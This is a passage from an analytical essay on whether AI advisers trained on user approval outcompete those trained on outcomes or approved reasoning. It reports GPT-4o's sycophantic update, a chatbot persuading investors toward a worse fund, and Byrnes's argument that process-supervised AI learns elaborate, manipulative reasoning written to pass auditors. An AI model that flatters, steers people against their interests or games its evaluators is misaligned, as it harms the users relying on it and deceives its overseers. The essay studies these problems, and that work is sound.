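El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. This supports the idea that a model can learn to appeal to people by training on a simulated audience.

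The audience in this experiment chose a product after reading a pitch, without ever using it. The owner is in a similar position when she first picks an adviser. A watch case, however, is an experience good, so a customer who discovers that hers is not silicone can return it or leave a bad review. The experiment leaves out returns and reviews, which makes it unrealistic for watch cases but more realistic for advice about factories.

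### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update unintentionally made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, a fault that AI researchers call sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes sycophancy as tailoring answers to evaluators' quirks instead of improving the answers.

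According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

The tests before the release matter most for the argument. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI gave some users the new version and compared their reactions with those of users who still had the old one. Users reacted positively to the new version. A few of the company's testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had told its testers to look at tone and style and had not asked them about sycophancy. The company decided to launch because of the positive user reactions.

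OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which weakened other signals. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a statement published on April 29, 2025, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

This is the best evidence that an approval-optimized AI can pass a company's own tests while getting worse. OpenAI had an obvious interest in keeping its customers, and it had staff who knew about sycophancy. But both the training signal and the launch test measured how users felt in the short term, so the test could not detect a problem the signal had caused.

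But OpenAI began to withdraw the update after only three days. Users had complained loudly, and nobody could yet have measured an effect on the company's market share. OpenAI also promised to train its models to be less sycophantic, let more users test new versions before release and expand its evaluations. It said 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week by then, so it had a reputation to protect.

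The complaints worked because the flattery was easy to see. Users could post the extravagant praise they got for a foolish plan, and anyone could judge it at a glance. If an AI were slightly too optimistic about demand for new factories, users would have no such obviously bad answer to post.

### A chatbot that recommends the worse fund

Besides flattering a customer, a seller may want her to buy a particular product. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) measured how far a chatbot can steer her. Participants decided how much to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same fictional share index but charged different fees. One fund charged 2 units per payment and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units per payment and 3% of the final value.

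The fund with the higher percentage fee is better for anyone who pays in up to 66 units per period, and the other is better from 67 units up. This holds however the market performs, so each participant had one right choice. Someone who paid in 100 units per period and chose the wrong fund ended up with only about 2% less.

Some participants chose a fund alone, while others first chatted with an adviser, either OpenAI's GPT-5 mini or another participant. A random draw determined which of the two funds the adviser promoted. GPT-5 mini had access to the fees and the amount invested, and in a separate check where the researchers asked it neutrally, it identified the better fund 99% of the time.

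| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Another participant | 80% | 49% |
| Participant who reported working as a financial adviser | 82% | 38% |

Without advice, 64% chose the better fund. The same chatbot could therefore do a lot of good or harm, and it did both more effectively than the untrained people did. The comparison with the professionals is less certain, because only 200 investors talked to a professional.

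Being able to solve the problem alone did little to protect participants from bad advice. Among those for whom the fund with the lower percentage fee was better, 88% chose it without help, but only 48% did when the neutrally presented chatbot argued for the other fund. Many who chose correctly without help may have just looked for the lower percentage without working out the total cost, which would have left them with little to say against a fluent argument.

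Greubel and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini score the conversations for persuasiveness from 1 to 9. The chatbot averaged 6.2 and the human advisers 4.7, and each extra point was associated with a chance of taking the promoted fund that was 6.6 percentage points higher. Asking a model to grade its own conversations is questionable, but scores from another company's model gave similar results. In this task, the chatbot was persuasive whether or not it was right.

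Investors using the bank's chatbot knew that the bank could earn a bonus from their choice, but this knowledge made no measurable difference. Disclosure worked better in Erlei's market, where buyers learned the AI's exact aim and could go to another seller. The investors in the fund experiment each had only one adviser and did not know which fund paid the bonus, so the warning was of little use to them.

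When the bank's chatbot promoted the worse fund, 65% of investors chose it, compared with 36% of those who had no advice. A bank that earned more on that fund could therefore gain noticeably from such a chatbot. The experiment does not show that competition would produce one, because the researchers instructed the chatbot to steer people.

The bank's customers would be somewhat less satisfied if its chatbot promoted the worse fund. On a five-point scale, investors gave the neutral chatbot an average of 4.08 for promoting the better fund and 3.75 for promoting the worse one. For the bank's chatbot, the figures were 3.98 and 3.76. Investors whom the AI had persuaded to make a worse choice were therefore still fairly satisfied.

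That small gap counts in favor of training on users' reactions. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by about one point, a developer would need only about 145 ratings of each version of the neutral chatbot to detect the gap by the usual statistical standards. Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low satisfaction could prompt a review of an adviser, though they don't think ratings can replace a comparison of the products. Ratings may have differed because investors could see the fees and some sensed that the argument was flawed. Someone getting advice about a factory would have fewer such facts to check.

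### From good impressions to market share

These experiments show that approval can diverge from quality, and that training or instructions can widen the gap. None followed customers over several years in which they could return to an adviser or leave it. Evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had nothing to buy, the simulated shoppers chose once, and the investors could not change advisers. The claim that the more persuasive seller wins the larger share of a market for advice whose results appear slowly is therefore still an inference.

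One reason to doubt this argument is that rivals can copy the appearance of effectiveness. If every developer learns to write equally persuasive answers, persuasion no longer wins anyone customers, although a developer that gave it up would lose them. Buyers may then choose based on the small part of quality they can see. Every developer still neglects the part they can't see, so buyers get the same poor advice from all of them, and no developer gains market share.

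Early sellers might also keep their customers for reasons largely unrelated to persuasion. Forethought points out that people may trust an early, imperfect AI tool and be slow to replace it with a better one. It also expects early systems to influence what users want from later ones. Customers used to an adviser that never hesitates may mistake a more honest adviser's "I don't know" for incompetence.

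Buyers also differ in how much they value quality. A bank with thousands of finished loans values it highly because it can count its losses, so a developer that sells mainly to banks has little reason to work on making its model's advice sound good. The same developer might find that such work increases sales of a general chatbot to small firms. If it offered both groups the same model, the small firms would benefit from the bank's records, at least on questions that resemble lending decisions.

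The strongest reply to the argument is that developers must protect their reputations, and in the GPT-4o episode this pressure worked within days. But customers complain only about what they notice, so developers learn to remove the flattery that draws complaints, and the methods that draw none remain. Similarly, the programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues came to make fewer of the errors that evaluators usually looked for, but no fewer errors overall. An adviser without the obvious flattery would be more pleasant to use, and the owner would have even less reason to doubt what it told her about the factory.

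## Ways in which long-run results become visible to buyers

The factory owner can learn little about the quality of an AI's advice from her own results, and not much more from reading its answers. But people who buy other things they can't judge can often get information from someone else. Pension funds hire consultants to pick fund managers, and some American states have published death rates for heart surgery. If a credible source told buyers which AI gives the best advice, a developer could profit from giving better advice even if no single customer could tell that it was better. The fourth premise of the argument for weak pressure is that buyers have no such source.

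### Pooling everyone's results

Suppose two developers each have 100,000 clients who make one large decision a year. Three years later, when the first year's results are known, each developer can measure its share of right answers to within about 0.3 percentage points. Each would have 65 times the roughly 1,530 decisions per system that the owner needed to tell 60% from 55%.

This calculation treats each client's luck as separate, but a recession can ruin thousands of sensible factories in the same year. If the results of any two clients have a correlation of ρ, then n results carry only as much information as

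n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, 100,000 results are worth about 100, and the developers could reliably detect only a gap of about 20 points. A recession that hurt both groups of clients equally would drop out of the comparison. But an AI that recommends more factories than its rival will look wise after a boom and foolish after a slump. To be sure of a five-point difference, the developers might have to average over about fifteen years of decisions, and neither will sell the same model for that long.

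Success rates can also mislead buyers because AIs' clients bring different problems. A better AI might be right on 70% of easy decisions and 40% of hard ones, and a worse AI on 65% and 35%. If half of the better AI's clients have easy decisions, it is right 55% of the time. If 80% of the worse AI's clients have easy decisions, it is right 59% of the time and looks like the better product. Failures may also go unreported. If successful clients are twice as likely to report back, an AI that is right half the time will seem to be right 67% of the time.

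A careful developer could correct for much of this by recording each client's situation in advance and following up with everybody. Buyers would still have to take the developer's word for the result, and the case of investment consultants shows how much self-reported records can overstate performance. These consultants tell pension funds and other large investors which fund managers to hire, and they advertise how well their picks have done. *Investment Consultants’ Claims about Their Own Performance* (Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) found no evidence that the picks added significant value. The consultants had compared their picks with market benchmarks instead of similar funds, included simulated and backfilled returns, counted products only if they kept their rating, and left some products out without explanation.

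An AI developer could easily do the same by reporting what its newest model would have advised about old decisions, or by counting only clients who renewed. Outsiders would find this hard to check. The published version of *Virtual reality?* (Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used non-public data from the consultants and the UK regulator.

### Why a good record might stay secret

Economic theory gives a reason to expect good sellers to publish their records voluntarily. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that buyers can infer low quality when a seller discloses nothing. Suppose buyers know that three AIs are right 60%, 55% and 50% of the time, but not which is which. If no developer publishes a record, buyers expect 55% from each AI. The developer of the best AI therefore gains by publishing its 60%. Buyers then expect 52.5% from the other two, so the developer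 with 55% publishes as well, and buyers can work out that the remaining AI is right 50% of the time.

This reasoning holds only if disclosures are truthful and cheap, and buyers are suspicious of sellers that disclose nothing. Buyers must also know that such a seller has results it is withholding, but a developer that released its model this year can truthfully say that it has no three-year results.

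Fishman and Hagerty (2003) dropped another assumption, that every buyer understands what a seller discloses. They found that if too few buyers understand, sellers may disclose nothing voluntarily, and a legal duty to disclose can then help the buyers who do. Most owners would struggle to tell whether a developer had adjusted properly for easy clients. Good and bad developers' technical reports would look much alike to them, so a good developer has little reason to pay for one. Certification failed for a similar reason in Zhang, Li and Bao's model.

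A regulator could require every developer to follow up with the same share of its clients, classify their decisions in the same way and give an auditor the data. But the results would still take three years to appear, and the data wouldn't show how factories that were never built would have performed.

### Funds, surgeons and forecasters

Investors have had decades of public records on mutual funds, but the records have helped them less than one might expect. Mark Carhart (1997) found that fees, trading costs and common patterns in share returns explained nearly all of the tendency for good funds to stay good. The main exception was that the worst funds tended to stay bad. Luck is a large part of the problem. If a fund beats the market by 2 points a year on average, but typically lands 6 points away from that average, it would take about 70 years of results to show its skill by the usual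 statistical standards.

Large investors pay consultants to help them choose better funds. Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez (2014), in *Picking winners?*, examined recommendations from consultants with a 90% share of the consulting market, which covers $25 trillion in assets. Soft factors influenced the recommendations more than the funds' past performance did. This can be reasonable, since past performance predicts so little. But Sanders (2017), in *Picking Winners?*, a digest of the published paper, reports no evidence that the recommendations added value, although investors tended to follow them and moved a lot of money as a result.

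These investors are among the most professional buyers, yet they ended up with a second credence good, the consultant's advice, on top of the first. They may have had other reasons to pay for it, since a pension fund that followed its consultant's advice can blame the consultant if the manager does badly.

Surgery produces clearer results than investment, and report cards on heart surgeons in Pennsylvania made surgeons try to improve. But doctors can also improve their figures by avoiding patients who are likely to die. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite, 2003) found that after report cards appeared in New York and Pennsylvania, surgery shifted toward healthier patients, and sicker patients did worse. The paper concluded that the report cards left patients worse off overall, at least in the short run.

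An AI with a public record could likewise avoid hard questions or answer them vaguely. A tester can correct for this by putting the same thousand questions to every AI on the market in an afternoon and counting refusals as failures. Surgeons can't be compared this way because two of them can't perform the same operation on the same patient.

Forecasting tournaments do roughly this. Their questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so no AI can have read the answers during training. The owner needed about 470 shared questions to tell her two best advisers apart, and a tournament could include that many in a few months, while the models are still on sale. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best language model on ForecastBench, its continuing test of this kind, was ahead of ordinary members of the public but behind superforecasters, people with outstanding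 records in earlier tournaments. Models have improved a great deal since then.

Buyers of advice whose results take years to appear need to know whether skill on questions that resolve in months carries over to longer ones. Some of it probably does, because good forecasters in both cases look up how often similar things have happened and avoid overconfidence. But questions about next month reward close attention to the news, while a factory's success depends on slow changes in demand and on how rivals respond. Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied forecasts of up to 25 years that experts made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. This suggests that long-range skill depends on the subject, though the study was of people.

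Forethought imagines people looking up anyone's record of accuracy in a few clicks, and comparing AI systems on tests that would also put pressure on developers. It also warns that people could trust systems that don't track the truth and have no way of noticing. A record of short-term forecasts could lead to either outcome. If an AI has a five-point lead on those forecasts and half of it carries over to long-run questions, buyers who follow the record get better advice, but if none of it does, they pay extra for skill that doesn't help with those questions.

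The owner could learn more from short forecasts by choosing ones closely related to her decision. She could ask each AI what the factory will cost, when it will open and how many orders it will have after six months. If an AI is badly wrong about the building costs, she has a warning two years before the profits arrive. But she can't score any of these forecasts if she doesn't build.

### Trials that measured what happened

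A randomized trial can address both luck and the lack of a comparison group. It gives the advice to some people but not to similar others, and the difference in their results shows the effect of the advice.

The trial closest to the owner's situation took place in Kenya with 640 small-business owners. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of them an adviser on WhatsApp based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and gave the others a standard business guide. The median participant was 26 and had run their business for a year. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, 80% of the owners had never used a generative AI tool.

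On average, the AI had no detectable effect on revenue and profit over the next two months. But businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of it. Those that had been doing well may have gained about 15%, though this gain was not quite statistically significant on its own. The difference between the two groups was significant, and the researchers had planned the comparison in advance.

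The 2024 draft suggested that the split arose because struggling owners asked about harder problems. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version published in *Management Science*, instead attributes it to the two groups acting on different pieces of advice. Their questions and the AI's answers did not seem to differ in ways that mattered. A certificate stating that the adviser has no average effect would therefore have misled nearly everybody. To predict whether the advice would help her, a buyer would have to know how good she is at choosing among suggestions, and struggling owners may not know that they are bad at it.

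A larger test comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit and raise a yellow or red alert if something seems wrong. Two of the studies of this tool looked at how patients fared afterwards. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked for Penda or OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without the tool in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomized trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

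| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 39,849 visits | 9,347 patients in the main analysis |
| Doctors' ratings of the written records | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI | Diagnoses and treatment plans more often appropriate with AI |
| Patients who did badly, without and with AI | 4.3% and 3.8% not feeling better | 2.0% and 2.2% with treatment failure within 14 days |
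| Opinions of the care | All surveyed clinicians with AI said it improved their care | Patients equally satisfied with and without AI |

Neither difference in patients' results was statistically significant. If the clinics had relied on doctors' ratings or their own staff's opinions, they would have been confident that the tool worked. The tool may well work, but the trial showed only that any benefit over two weeks was probably modest.

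Treatment failures were rare, so a modest benefit was hard to detect. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall in failures from 2.0% to 1.8% would take about 73,000 patients in each group. Agweyu and colleagues mention simulations in which more than 100,000 patients were needed in total, and one of the researchers told NPR, in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, that it would take about 139,000.

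The results are also easy to quote selectively. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the AI. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR reported a 23% decrease and explained that it was not significant, but did not give the raw rates. A developer could advertise the decrease without explaining that it was not significant.

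Even good advice from an AI helps only if people follow it. The researchers had experts review 1,000 cases with red alerts, and they considered 92% of the AI's outputs at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in about 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. The trial therefore measured both the tool and how clinicians used it, which is useful to a clinic but makes it harder to rank one AI above another.

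PATH (2025), the health organization that sponsored the trial, announced it in March 2025. The results appeared on June 26, 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). It therefore took about fifteen months to learn what had happened to patients within 14 days. If the trial had measured a three-year outcome, it would have taken more than four years, and few people would still have been using the model it tested.

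Trials also need funding, which the Gates Foundation provided in this case. Running the AI cost about 4 cents per patient, so a company selling such a tool would need a great many patients to recover the cost of a trial. Each company is less willing to fund one because others that build on the same model could cite the results for free.

### Hospitals that bought before anyone had checked

The American software company Epic sold hospitals a prediction tool that performed much worse in outside tests than in Epic's own. Hospitals bought it even though they should find it easier than the factory owner to demand evidence, since they employ experts, keep detailed records and learn what happened to most patients within days.

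In 2018, Epic released a tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compared Epic's figures for this and other tools with those from outside studies. The figures measure the chance that a tool ranks a random patient who has the problem above a random patient who doesn't. A perfect tool scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

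| What the tool predicts | Epic's figure | Outside studies combined |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in the hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's first sepsis model could have had poor results even if Epic didn't cheat. Epic develops its models on data from a few hospitals, and a model often does worse elsewhere. The first sepsis model also used antibiotic orders as a warning sign. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the possible reasons for the poor results. Doctors who order antibiotics often suspect an infection already, so the model could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected one.

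Among the outside tests of the sepsis model that Patel and colleagues include, the earliest dates from 2021, three years after the model's release. At the alert level used in that test, the model caught a third of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right.

Epic released a new version in 2022. Wong and colleagues tested it at four health systems, each of which had adjusted the model to its own patients. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the old version at every site. The product therefore improved after outsiders published bad results, though it is impossible to say how much those results contributed. It still raised many false alarms. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

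By August 2025, six months before this test appeared, organizations running 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organizations still used the old one. Hospitals could have checked either version against their own records, and some did, but many bought it before checking. One reason may be that the tool comes from the company that already supplies their patient records system, so accuracy had little to do with the choice. Visible results put pressure on sellers only if buyers look at them and can easily switch.

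### Paying only for advice that works

A developer could also charge clients only when its answer proves right, so that its fee reflects how often the system is right. Suppose it costs $1,000 to serve a client. An outcome-optimized system that is right 60% of the time breaks even at a fee of $1,667, while an approval-optimized one that is right 50% of the time needs $2,000. Buyers could then choose the lowest fee. The developer risks only its fee, unlike one that is liable for losses.

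Some AI companies already charge in a similar way. In 2025, Intercom charged 99 cents for each customer-service case that its chatbot Fin resolved, and Zendesk and Sierra also charged for customer service by results. Although the result arrives within minutes, it is partly a guess. Intercom counted a case as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for more help, so the case of a customer who gave up in frustration could count as resolved.

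There is little sign of AI vendors charging by results for advice that takes years to prove right. Some people whose work takes a long time are paid by results. Hedge funds keep part of their clients' profits, and American lawyers often take a share of what a client wins. But fund managers can use market prices to measure their results, and a court or settlement determines how much a lawyer's client receives.

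The owner and the developer would have to agree on what counts as success. If she pays only when a factory makes a profit, the developer earns nothing for talking her out of a bad one. If half of all proposed factories would be profitable, a developer whose AI always recommends building collects the fee from 50% of clients. The outcome-optimized AI recommends only 60% of the good factories, so its developer collects from 30%. The fee therefore favors an AI that recommends every factory. Liability for failures has the opposite problem, because it favors an AI that recommends none. To reward accuracy, the owner would also have to pay for correct warnings, but nobody can show that an unbuilt factory would have failed.

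A developer that borrows at 10% a year until the fees come in must also charge about $2,220 instead of $1,667. And it still earns little from better advice compared with what that advice is worth. Raising accuracy from 55% to 60% is worth $50,000 per decision to an owner who loses $1 million from each wrong answer, but at a fee of $1,667 it earns the developer only $83. With 100,000 clients, that comes to $8.3 million a year, which might pay for some outcome training, though a small developer couldn't afford it.

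### Letting an AI do the checking

The cheapest outside check on an AI is a second AI. Suppose two advisers answer yes-or-no questions, are each right 60% of the time, and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 52% of questions, and when they agree they are right 69% of the time. When they disagree, the owner knows to be careful. But agreement is weaker evidence if they share mistakes, as language models trained on much the same text probably do. A second opinion may also improve her decision without showing her which adviser to keep.

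An AI can also help with a problem specific to buying information. A buyer can't judge a market report until she has read it, and by then she has no reason to pay for it. Economists call this the buyer's inspection paradox. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) describes an earlier proposal called the Information Bazaar, in which a language model reads the report on the buyer's behalf and decides whether it is worth the price. If the model decides against buying, the buyer never sees the report, and the program can discard what it read, which a human agent could hardly promise to do.

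A buyer can't tell from reading the report what the seller left out. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh illustrate this with numbers that fit the factory example. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 10% chance that her main rival will close. A seller knows that the rival has missed a loan payment, which would raise her estimate to 40%. He also knows that a new lender has stepped in, which would lower it to 20%. By the paper's formula for what information is worth to someone who has just read it, the missed payment alone is worth about seven times as much as both facts together, so an honest seller who reported both would earn less.

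Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose letting other sellers provide information about the offer. Before the owner's AI buys the report, another seller can sell it the news about the lender, and a third can comment on that news. The AI remembers what it bought at each stage when it makes the next decision. They prove that a perfectly rational buyer would choose this procedure in advance over any other that meets their conditions, and they have built a working version.

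This could expose a lot of misleading advice, because a rival developer would earn money by pointing out what an adviser had left out. But it reveals only what some seller already knows, and no seller knows what demand the owner will face next year. If two sellers offer forecasts, her AI has to decide which is better, and she can't judge that AI any more easily than she can judge the advisers. The pension funds had the same difficulty with their consultants.

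The checker still has some advantages. It needs no commission from the advisers, and the owner can test some of its work, for example by planting an error in a business plan and seeing whether the checker finds it. It could also keep every adviser's answers and pool the results of thousands of owners in a record that no adviser controls, though the owner would still have to wait for those results.

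### Which fields these routes can reach

| Route | Where it works best | Time until it can guide a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled records | Loans, insurance claims and common treatments | As long as the result takes, or many years longer if clients share the same luck |
| Public forecasting records | Questions with a clear answer within a year | Months |
| Independent trials | Problems that thousands of people have in common | About a year more than the result takes |
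| Payment by result | Results that both sides can observe | Minutes to months |
| AI on the buyer's side | Factual errors and omissions | Immediately, if someone already knows the truth |

Banks can use most of these routes, and so can hospitals that choose to check long-run results. Premise 4 is false for these buyers, or soon could be. Companies that buy AI for customer service hardly need these routes, because they see results quickly.

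Even if millions of people follow an AI's pension advice, their results all depend on the same few decades of stock-market history, so they are weak evidence of whether the advice was good. A trial would take so long that the AI would be several generations out of date by the end. Buyers can still check the advice for known mistakes, such as high fees.

Long-run results are harder to see for national policy and for a company's entry into a new country. There are few comparable cases, and nobody can randomly assign countries to follow an AI's economic plan, although a government can sometimes test a smaller measure first. Factories fall in between. Many firms build them, but the firms differ a lot and the same recessions affect them all. The best evidence a factory owner could have by next year is probably the AI's record of short-term forecasts about building costs and orders in her industry.

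## What this means for AI trained on approved reasoning

A developer that can't wait three years for results can instead train its AI on approved reasoning and sell it this year. This training doesn't require anyone to see outcomes. But the developer still has to win customers, and they can't see outcomes either.

### Why a system might stay process-supervised

In Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun describe training on process and training on outcomes as attractors, meaning that a developer who has settled on one finds it hard to leave. Developers are drawn toward outcomes because they can almost always improve a system's final score, on any one measure, by adjusting all its parts together. Suppose an AI adviser has one part that estimates demand and another that estimates building costs. After enough joint adjustment, the first part produces whatever number helps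 the score, and nobody can check it as an estimate of demand.

A process-supervised system might resist this if one part proposed changes to the system and gave reasons for them, and another part reviewed the proposals. The reviewer would reject a change that raised the score but made the parts' roles less clear. Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that this second attractor is weaker, because it works only within a single system and needs a fairly clear distinction between parts with a definite role and parts without one. They also note that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole replaced more structured ones.

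In a comment on the post, Vendrov asked why anyone running such a system would add a reviewer with that rule. He argued that operators would in practice face strong pressure to optimize the whole system for the outcome metric. He thought process-based systems were more likely to win because their parts can be reused. A robot arm that combines a general vision network with a general movement network may cost much less than one trained as a whole, since many products share the cost of each part.

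In his objection, Vendrov assumes that operators have an outcome to optimize for. A developer that sells advice about factories gets ratings and renewals long before it gets results, so the pressure he describes becomes pressure to raise them. The closest rival of a process-supervised adviser is therefore an AI optimized for approval, which a developer that gives in to the pressure will end up selling.

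### Buyers who go by price, ratings or reasoning

In the example of the owner and her advisers, the process-supervised system is right 55% of the time, the approval-optimized system 50%, and the outcome-optimized system 60%. How well each sells depends on what buyers look at.

Suppose first that buyers see no difference between the answers and choose the cheapest product. Process supervision is expensive because people have to judge every step. CeSIA, a French center for AI safety, gives the example of an AI that designs computer chips. A developer can score a finished design by its power consumption and size, but needs expert knowledge to judge each step of the layout. If experts review 20,000 of the adviser's answers, each with ten steps, at $15 a step, the review costs $3 million, or $30 for each of 100,000 clients. Adding $30 to the price can lose the sale, even though the five extra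 points of accuracy are worth $50,000 per decision to the owner.

The winner in this market is probably whichever general-purpose chatbot costs least to run. It may not be optimized for approval either, because a developer has no reason to collect ratings that don't affect sales. Vendrov's point about reuse suggests a way the process-supervised system could compete. If a hundred products of similar size shared the reviewed parts, the extra cost would fall to 30 cents per client, too little to affect many sales. The outcome-optimized system does worst, since its developer also has to follow up with clients and wait for results.

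If buyers go by ratings, the approval-optimized system wins because its developer trained it to get high ratings. The developer of the process-supervised system can reduce the gap by having its AI write several answers, keeping those that the evaluators approve, and showing the client the one that users would probably rate highest. (Stuhlmüller and Byun's mixed business adviser works in much the same way, but selects by predicted long-term results instead of ratings.) If the ratings of approved answers typically lie 0.3 stars from their average, the best of four would score about 0.3 stars above it. This doesn't reduce accuracy as long as the evaluators catch every flaw. When they miss some, the selection favors the flaws that users like. The approval-optimized system also keeps an advantage because it can use answers that an evaluator would have rejected.

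The process-supervised system does best when buyers or their auditors inspect the reasoning, because its evaluators have already looked for the faults an auditor looks for. An outcome-optimized system may recommend the right investment for reasons nobody can follow.

Suppose an auditor accepts 90% of the process-supervised system's recommendations, 70% of the outcome-optimized system's and 60% of the approval-optimized system's. A buyer who compares these figures picks the process-supervised one. She may still be choosing the wrong product. If she falls back on her own judgment whenever the auditor objects, and is then right half the time, the outcome-optimized system would leave her right 57% of the time and the process-supervised one 54.5%. The process-supervised system would be better for her only if the auditor accepted fewer than 45% of its rival's recommendations. (This assumes that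 the advice an auditor rejects is as accurate as the advice he accepts. If good auditors reject mostly bad advice, both figures are higher.)

### Advice that a trustee can defend

Some buyers have a legal reason to care about reasoning. In the United States, trustees, who invest money for other people, must follow the prudent investor rule. Under New Hampshire General Court's *564-B:9-905 Reviewing Compliance*, compliance depends on the trustee's conduct, not her return, and a return below that of a financial index is not evidence against her. Under Iowa Legislature's *633A.4308 Reviewing compliance*, courts likewise judge compliance by the circumstances at the time of the decision, "not by hindsight". Pennsylvania's version, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Judgment of fiduciary's decisions*, describes its rules as "standards of conduct and not of outcome or performance".

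Other fields with slow or uncertain results have similar rules. Under the business judgment rule, American courts generally don't second-guess company directors who informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest, even if the decision lost money. Conversely, in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against directors who had approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, although the price was well above the market value of the shares. In medicine, courts apply the standard of care by comparing what a doctor did with what a competent doctor would have done, so a patient's death does not by itself prove negligence.

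These rules make sense where luck affects results. Amstat News (2026), the magazine of the American Statistical Association, warns that judging decisions only by outcomes rewards luck and penalizes sound decisions. If courts judged trustees by results, a trustee who followed the best of the three AI systems would look negligent four times in ten.

A trustee therefore needs advice she can defend before the results are in. Under the Texas Property Code's *Uniform Prudent Investor Act*, a trustee who delegates investment decisions must take reasonable care in selecting the agent, setting the terms and periodically reviewing the agent's actions. Texas adopted these rules in 2003, with human agents in mind, and it isn't clear that an AI would count as an agent. But a cautious trustee would probably want to take the same steps with an AI, and a process-supervised system gives her a chain of reasoning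 she can check and keep on file.

This is a selling point, but it protects the trustee more than the people whose money she invests. Her legal position depends more on whether her reasoning looks careful to a court than on whether it was right.

An outcome-optimized AI with an independently audited record can share the legal advantage of process supervision, because choosing an adviser for such a record is also careful conduct and should be easy to defend. And many buyers, such as an owner who pays for her factory with her own money, won't have to explain their decisions in court, though a bank may ask for their reasons before lending to them.

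### Reasoning written for the evaluator

The case against process supervision is that an AI may learn to produce reasoning for show. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a version of this argument in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023). He discusses process supervision as it was explained to him by Holden Karnofsky, who writes about risks from advanced AI. In this setup, the AI works on a problem without access to the outside world, then prints a proposed step. Auditors examine some of these proposals before anyone carries them out, and the AI is trained only on their verdicts.

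Byrnes concedes that this trains an AI to propose steps that look better than they are. He expects its explanations to become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and false where the auditors can't check. According to Byrnes, Karnofsky replies that this is not the kind of habit that leads to an AI escaping human control, and Byrnes is inclined to agree.

That reply reassures people who worry about catastrophe, but it doesn't help the factory owner, who was trying to avoid an adviser whose proposals look better than they are. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) points out that process supervision shares this weakness with reward models built from users' preferences, because both judge text the AI wrote. An evaluator who reads that demand will grow by 8% a year sees only the AI's claim. He can check it against the industry's figures, but then the review costs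 more than $15 a step.

Byrnes's larger complaint is that process supervision could make AI less competitive. AI safety researchers use "alignment tax" to mean the performance or money a developer gives up by using a safer method. Byrnes expects process supervision to carry a very high alignment tax for future AI that can run long projects, perhaps so high that an AI trained this way could do nothing significant.

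One of his reasons is that auditors know too little about the project. Suppose an AI designing an airplane proposes to email a bolt supplier and ask what temperature the factory tempers its steel at. This may be an excellent idea, but an auditor can't tell without understanding much of the design. To train the AI well, the auditor would have to pick this proposal out of thousands that look much like it, and at some point he would be redoing the project himself.

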